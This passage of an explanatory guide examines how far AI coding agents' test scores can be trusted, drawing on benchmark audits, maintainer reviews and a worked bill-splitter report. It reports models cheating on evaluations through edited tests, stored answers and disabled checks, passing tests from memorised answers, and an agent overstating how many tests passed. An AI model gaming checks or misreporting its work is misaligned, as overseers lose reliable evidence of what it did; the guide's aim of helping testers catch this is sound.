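| SWE-ABS | 11,041 | 2,184 (19.8%) | Added generated tests |
| Yao and colleagues | 805 | 61 (7.6%) | Wrote tests for each patch and reviewed them against the request |

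The percentages come from different models' patches, so they don't show which method is best. The 19.8% may be too high, because SWE-ABS writes its tests with access to the reference patch. Its creators inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks, found some tied to details of that patch in 53 tasks, and revised or removed those tests before the count. When Yao and colleagues ran SWE-ABS on three other benchmarks, their own audit confirmed only half of its rejections.

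PatchDiff also compared how each patch and the developers' fix behaved and found suspicious differences in 260 of the 877. The researchers examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 wrong and four correct. They could not settle the other 51 because the issues didn't specify the correct behaviour. The share of wrong patches among the 77 could therefore be from 29% to 95%.

Maintainers may reject a patch even if it does what the issue asks. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 AI-written patches without telling them who wrote the patches. The maintainers accepted only 68% of 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68% to correct for their strictness. After this correction, the maintainers would still have rejected about half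 of the AI-written patches that passed the tests, and the models' scores were on average 24 points lower than their test scores.

The maintainers rejected some patches because they did not fix the issue or broke other code, and others because of poor style. The agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, and the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR therefore warns against treating test scores as a measure of usefulness, but does not claim that the result shows a limit on what agents can do. Someone commissioning software has reason to write down any requirements about style and maintainability, since ordinary tests won't check them.

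### Correct patches that failed

Adding tests to a suite can lower a score but cannot raise it, because any program that passes the larger suite also passes the smaller one. The studies above could therefore detect only scores that were too high. Audits of failed attempts have also found scores that were too low.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one test for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, imports a function called get_annotation. That name does not appear in the issue, so a correct solution that uses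 another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour missing from the description. The tests for one SymPy change, for instance, check its fixes for three issues, but the benchmark describes only one.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which a model often failed. Flawed tests cause some failures, so the share of flawed problems will be higher in this group than across the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems are flawed. Epoch AI, another research organisation, had once estimated the share at only 5% to 10%. The 23% that Aggarwal and Hu's two models flagged fits OpenAI's audit better.

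The METR and OpenAI results can both be right, although they appear to conflict. Many of the tests may be unfair, while most of the patches that fail them are bad anyway. The maintainers in METR's study also reviewed failing patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one (3.7%). With so few issues, the true share could be as high as 19%. METR counted a patch as valid only if a maintainer would merge it, so a working patch in poor style would not count against the tests. An unfair test can also reject a patch that is wrong for other reasons.

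OpenAI also found signs that models pass unfair tests from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description. One required an edit_only parameter that the description didn't mention. The model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1 or 4.2. If an agent passes a held-out test that depends on something the specification never mentions, the tester should check whether the agent has already seen the answer.

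OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks, but withdrew the advice in July 2026 after auditing the benchmark's 731 public tasks. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. Agents and a researcher then judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731), while engineers, five per task, separately judged 249 broken (34.1%). Neither group looked closely at the 445 tasks the filter had passed, so some broken tasks may be uncounted.

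"Broken" tasks here include those whose tests reject correct programs and those whose tests check so little that incomplete programs pass. Weak tests were the engineers' most common choice of main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the other review. The highest-scoring model has passed 80.3% of the public tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, because only 70% are sound.

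The two kinds of error may partly cancel out in a total, but the total doesn't show whether they do. Anyone relying on a large suite should therefore check some passes as well as some failures by hand.

### How the scoring rule changes the result

A total also depends on how the tester scores attempts that break the rules. In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, in a post that OpenAI had the right to approve. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR found more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent program.

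METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, roughly the same as Claude Opus 4.6's, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. METR also tried leaving them out, but this removed the data for several of the longest tasks. R&D World reports that this third estimate was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and that METR considered none of the three figures robust.

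The model's work was the same in all three cases. The estimates differ so much partly because a time horizon this long depends on a few very long tasks, so changing a few verdicts can change it greatly. The same number of changes would affect a pass rate over 1,200 tests less, but a report should still state how many passes involved edited tests, stored answers or a disabled check, and give the total with and without those passes.

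### What a run without failures shows

If the inputs are random and resemble those in real use, a simple calculation turns a number of passes into a limit on the failure rate. A program that fails on a share p of inputs will pass n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

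The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 passes and no failures, the failure rate is probably below 1%. An app that splits a million bills a month could still get up to 10,000 wrong at that rate. It takes 3,000 passes without a failure to lower the limit to 0.1%.

The rule doesn't apply to tests that someone picked by hand or that all resemble each other. For the 1,000 two-person tests, it would give a limit of 0.3%. But if a fifth of the app's bills are for ten people with equal weights, F2 gets 80% of those wrong, which is 16% of all bills.

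Deliberately awkward bills help find mistakes but can't show how often the code makes them on real bills, so it makes sense to run two sets of random tests, one full of awkward bills and one drawn from real bills. If a test fails and the agent repairs the code, the count of passed tests starts again at zero with new inputs.

The failure rate matters more when each piece of work builds on the last. In the chains of 20 requests studied by Cuadron and Gupta, agents failed 3% to 6% of requests. (Their rate of 8.6% for new failures is higher, probably because it includes requests built on code that was already broken.) If failures are independent, the chance of 20 requests without one is

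0.97^20 = 54% at a failure rate of 3%, and 0.94^20 = 29% at 6%

The actual results were close to this. Depending on the model, 28% to 56% of attempts finished a chain without missing a request or breaking an earlier test.

Failures weren't independent, though, because some chains were much harder than others. On 16% of the chains, all ten models failed at the first attempt, and on another 16%, all ten succeeded. When the risk varies like this, more chains finish without a failure than the average failure rate predicts. The calculation therefore gives a rough estimate for an average project but a poor one for any particular project.

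It is also hard to justify leaving an agent unchecked because of its past record. To have a 90% chance of completing 20 requests without a failure, an agent needs a failure rate of about 0.5% per request. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this reliability would take about 570 consecutive successes on similar requests, each confirmed by an independent check. It is easier to check the result of each request before making the next one.

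### A report that someone can act on

A useful report is organised by requirement instead of by number of tests. For each requirement, it lists the source of the expected answer, the wrong programs the check has rejected, and anything nobody checked. For example, a company wants a bill-splitter for its app. The agent's first version, F2, failed. Its second version rounds every share down and distributes the leftover cents starting from the top of the list.

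| Requirement | Source of the expected answer | Evidence | Wrong programs rejected | Not checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every share is a whole number of cents | Specification | 6,000 random bills | A version that returns 33⅓ cents | Totals above 1,000,000 cents |
| The shares add up to the total | Specification | The same 6,000 bills | F1, F3 | Totals above 1,000,000 cents |
| Every share is less than one cent from its exact proportion, so a person with weight zero pays nothing | Specification, after the company tightened it | The same 6,000 bills, and six more worked out by hand | F2, F3, F4, F5 | Totals above 1,000,000 cents |
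| A bill on which every weight is zero produces an error | The company's decision | Ten such bills | F3, which returns zeros | How the app displays the error |
| Refunds | None, because the company has not decided how to split them | None | None | Everything |

The report also needs a few facts about how the tests ran:

- The tester restored the tests from a trusted copy and ran them on the delivered library in a clean environment.
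- All 6,016 tests ran and passed, with none skipped.
- When the tester disabled the splitting function, tests failed.
- The checks accepted three correct programs that hand out spare cents in different orders, which the specification allows.
- This was the agent's second attempt. After the first, the agent learned only which claim it had violated, and the tester generated new bills for the second.

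Half of the random bills came from the company's records for last year. Since none failed, the failure rate for bills like those is probably below 0.1%. The other half were deliberately awkward, so they don't affect that estimate.

The company can then decide by rules it set before seeing the results:

- Accept the program if every requirement has a check that passes, each check has rejected at least one plausible wrong program and no correct one, and the company can live with everything in the last column.
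- Reject it if even one valid input repeatedly gives a result that contradicts a stated requirement. For less serious requirements, the company can set a limit on the failure rate instead.
- Investigate if a test fails but nobody can say where its expected answer came from, if tests were skipped or crashed, if results vary between runs, or if disabling part of the program makes no test fail.

On this evidence, the company can accept the second version for bills of up to 1,000,000 cents, provided the app blocks refunds and larger bills. The company would have needed to investigate the agent's original message about 1,200 passing tests, because 30 of the tests never ran. Running them would have shown that the program was F2, and the company could have rejected it that day.
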